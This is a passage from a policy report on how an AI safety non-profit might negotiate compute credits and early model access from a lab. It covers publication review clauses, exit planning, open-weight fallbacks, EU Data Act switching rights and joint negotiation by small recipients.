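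The regulators also removed references to "reputation risk" from 15 joint guidance documents, according to Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance*. The change was part of an effort to stop banks from refusing customers for political reasons. As a side effect, bank examiners may ask less about how an arrangement looks to outsiders, and that appearance is one of the main problems with a large gift.

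NIST is revising its framework, and in April it released a concept note on using AI in critical infrastructure. DORA's rules on contracts and exit plans remain in force. A pending EU package would change how firms report incidents under DORA, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

### What the non-profit should change, reserve and refuse

The review clause matters most. The lab should have 14 days to point out factual errors and information that would help attackers, and the non-profit should make the final decision on both. If the lab doesn't reply in time, the non-profit can publish. If a paper describes a flaw that the lab hasn't fixed, the non-profit could withhold the details of that flaw for up to 90 days, a common limit in computer security, and publish the rest.

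The non-profit should also ask for these changes:

- The credits last two years, or shrink in stages, so that it does not lose all of them on one day. French law would not allow a cloud provider to offer a business such a long credit.
- The lab gives 90 days' notice before it ends access or changes the terms. It may suspend access sooner only for a serious security problem.
- Early access has its own agreement, so that a dispute over one does not automatically end the other.
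- The non-profit may use and recommend competing models, and may publish the terms of the deal.
- The lab gives written permission for the safety tests that its usage policy would otherwise forbid.

During the credit year, the non-profit saves the $200,000 it usually spends on models. It should reserve $60,000 of this for moving its tools, which leaves a cushion of $140,000. Some funders want unspent grants back, so it should check with its own funders before counting on the money. How much of the gap the cushion covers depends on what the non-profit does with the extra $400,000 of usage.

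| Use of the extra $400,000 | Usage it wants in the next year | Gap | Gap after using the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on continuing work | $600,000 | $400,000 | $260,000 |
| Half on continuing work | $400,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| All on one-off experiments | $200,000 | None | None |

The first two rows are worse than they look, because the non-profit can spend the cushion only once and will face the full gap a year later. It should therefore use the extra credits mainly for work that will finish, such as one very large test of released models. If it wants to run a permanent monitoring service, it should first find a funder for the second year.

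The non-profit should refuse the offer if the lab insists on a right to block or rewrite papers, or on keeping the arrangement secret. Credits worth about $300,000 to the non-profit are a poor exchange for its credibility, which is probably why its donors support it. It should also refuse if it cannot reserve the $60,000 and the lab can also leave at short notice.

The non-profit could take the early access but pay for its own usage, or use the credits only for research that does not evaluate the lab. With the changes above, it should probably accept the whole offer, since $600,000 would let it run experiments it could not otherwise afford for years.

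### Protections and what they cost

| Protection | Benefit | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and transition periods | The customer can move while the service still works | The supplier may want a higher price, and a government order can override the contract |
| Review limited to security and factual errors | The author keeps control of the conclusions | The lab may share fewer secrets |
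| No exclusivity | Rivals have a reason to bid | The credit or discount may be smaller |
| Second supplier | A replacement already works | Extra usage bills and staff time |
| Open-weight fallback | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model | Somebody must run it, and it is less capable |
| Public disclosure | Readers can judge the result for themselves | It does little to reduce bias by itself |

A right to leave without giving a reason, known as termination for convenience, is usually easier to get for a small amount of shared capacity than for a new data centre. The supplier of a new data centre may have borrowed against the customer's promised payments, and the law firm Clifford Chance lists termination for convenience among the terms that lenders check. *GPUaaS*, a guide from the law firm A&O Shearman, says that contracts for rented AI chips often provide for early termination fees. It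 also recommends settling in advance who bears the risk of new export controls or sanctions. A customer should want the right to stop paying if government action ends the service.

A second supplier is useful only if the customer uses it regularly. The non-profit could run a tenth of its normal work, worth $20,000 a year, on another company's model. In the credit year, it would have to pay for this in cash from the $140,000 cushion, because the lab's credits can't be spent with a rival. It would also need an engineer to maintain the connection. In return, it would learn about most problems before it had to move, and the move might take two or three weeks instead of eight. Frontier labs use several suppliers for much the same reason.

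Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect against a complete loss of access. They are generally less capable than the best closed models, which matters more for some tasks than for others.

A good open-weight model should be able to sort transcripts or grade most answers. The non-profit should still test it on its own tasks, because a model with a good average benchmark score can be weak at the skill the non-profit needs. The non-profit will also need machines to run the model. Several companies usually host the same popular open-weight model for a fee, so a customer can change provider without changing the model, and the earlier results remain comparable.

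If the non-profit is studying a particular closed model, such as whether a lab's unreleased model deceives its users, it needs access to that model and can't substitute an open-weight one. The open-weight fallback still protects the non-profit's tools and other projects, so losing the lab's goodwill would do it less harm.

### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud computing and similar services since 12 September 2025, gives customers some of these protections by law. A provider may not require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must then complete the switch within 30 days, continue the service and help with the move. If the 30-day limit is technically impossible to meet, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and may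 take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. DLA Piper (2025) explains that these rights override a fixed term in the contract and also cover contracts signed before the act applied.

Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a customer what the switch costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for the switch at all, including for transferring the data out. Nordqvist points out that the customer must still pay its own engineers, the new supplier and for any overlap between the old and new suppliers. The ban would save the non-profit the $1,000 for data transfer but not the other $59,000, and the non-profit would still have to rewrite its code and repeat its tests.

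If a customer wants to use two clouds permanently, the old provider may still charge the actual cost of moving data between them. According to TechRound, Google has dropped this charge for some services, while Microsoft charges at cost.

The act may not help with the offers that create the most dependence. DLA Piper notes an exception for services provided temporarily for testing and evaluation, which could include many early-access programmes. Another exception covers services that a provider has largely built for one customer.

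It is also unclear how far the act covers AI models that customers use over the internet. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch competition regulator, ACM, addressed the question of scope in draft guidance from October 2026. ACM said that the act covers a service only if the customer uses it specifically for its shared computing capacity. Renting chips by the hour clearly meets this condition, but paying for a model's answers may not. However, ACM also wants doubtful parts of the definition interpreted broadly.

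It is also unclear how much a provider can charge a customer for leaving a fixed contract early. The act does not prohibit such fees, but Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) warns that regulators may question excessive ones, as well as terms that take back a discount when the customer leaves. A clause that made a start-up repay its credits if it switched could face the same objection.

The EU may soon change these rules. The Commission has proposed exemptions from some switching duties for smaller providers and for custom-made services. An amended text would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving early, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 but still had to negotiate a final text, according to White's *EU member states finalize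 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### Is there evidence that these measures work?

The evidence that customers get stuck is much stronger than the evidence that any particular protection frees them. In research ACM published in October 2026, Dutch energy suppliers wanted to depend less on the dominant clouds, but few had switched, because they feared high costs and disruption. Those that had switched were satisfied, according to Analist.nl's *ACM*. This is mildly encouraging for firms that overestimate the difficulty, but the companies that found it easiest to move probably moved first, so the others might have a worse experience.

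The Data Act has put pressure on providers to cut switching fees. Google went further than the law required on some data transfers, and providers must drop the remaining switching charges in January. It is too early to know whether more customers will leave as a result. The British finding that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year suggests that fees were only part of the problem.

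DORA requires the firms it covers to have exit plans, but there is hardly any public evidence of how well those plans work. No published study seems to compare firms that tested their plans with similar firms that did not, and companies rarely announce that a rehearsal failed. The Pentagon had difficulty replacing Claude quickly, which supports the general case for planning an exit.

The 14-day review, the separate approval and the size of the reserve in the non-profit example are based only on advice, however sensible. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI research groups that use such terms publish more criticism of their sponsors than groups that do not.

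### What small recipients can do together

Small recipients have little power to negotiate price or notice periods. A large lab will not redraft its standard terms for one customer that spends $200,000 a year, and many credit programmes let applicants only accept or decline fixed terms. Recipients have more power to negotiate publication rights, because a lab that wants credible outside evaluations needs the evaluators to look independent.

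Small recipients can ask for published standard clauses instead of drafting their own. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, issued on 29 October 2026, includes standard clauses on switching, exit and termination, intended especially for smaller firms. Customers can add single clauses to an existing contract, according to *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, a page published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A provider may still refuse a clause, but will find it harder to call it unreasonable when the Commission has recommended it.

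Organisations can also negotiate together. Analist.nl's *Toezichthouders* (2026) reports that in July 2026 five Dutch regulators, including ACM and the central bank, recommended that companies do this more often when they sign contracts with technology suppliers. The US government did something similar when one agency arranged AI deals for the rest. Ten safety non-profits that each spend $200,000 a year would bring a lab only $2 million. But if all ten refused a veto over their papers, the lab would have to drop the demand or do without most of the outside researchers it would like to name. Joint refusals can raise competition-law problems in some countries, so the group should take legal advice first.

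This could fail if one member accepts the lab's terms in exchange for a larger credit. A public list of the review and publication terms that each group has accepted would make such a deal harder to hide. It would also help newcomers, who now have to guess what others obtained.

An organisation can take some precautions without the provider's agreement. A two-person start-up, for example, can keep its prompts, test results and data in its own storage, set a reminder for 90 days before the credits expire, and try a rival's model on one task each month. While it still has little to lose by leaving, it can also decide how much it will pay when the free year ends.
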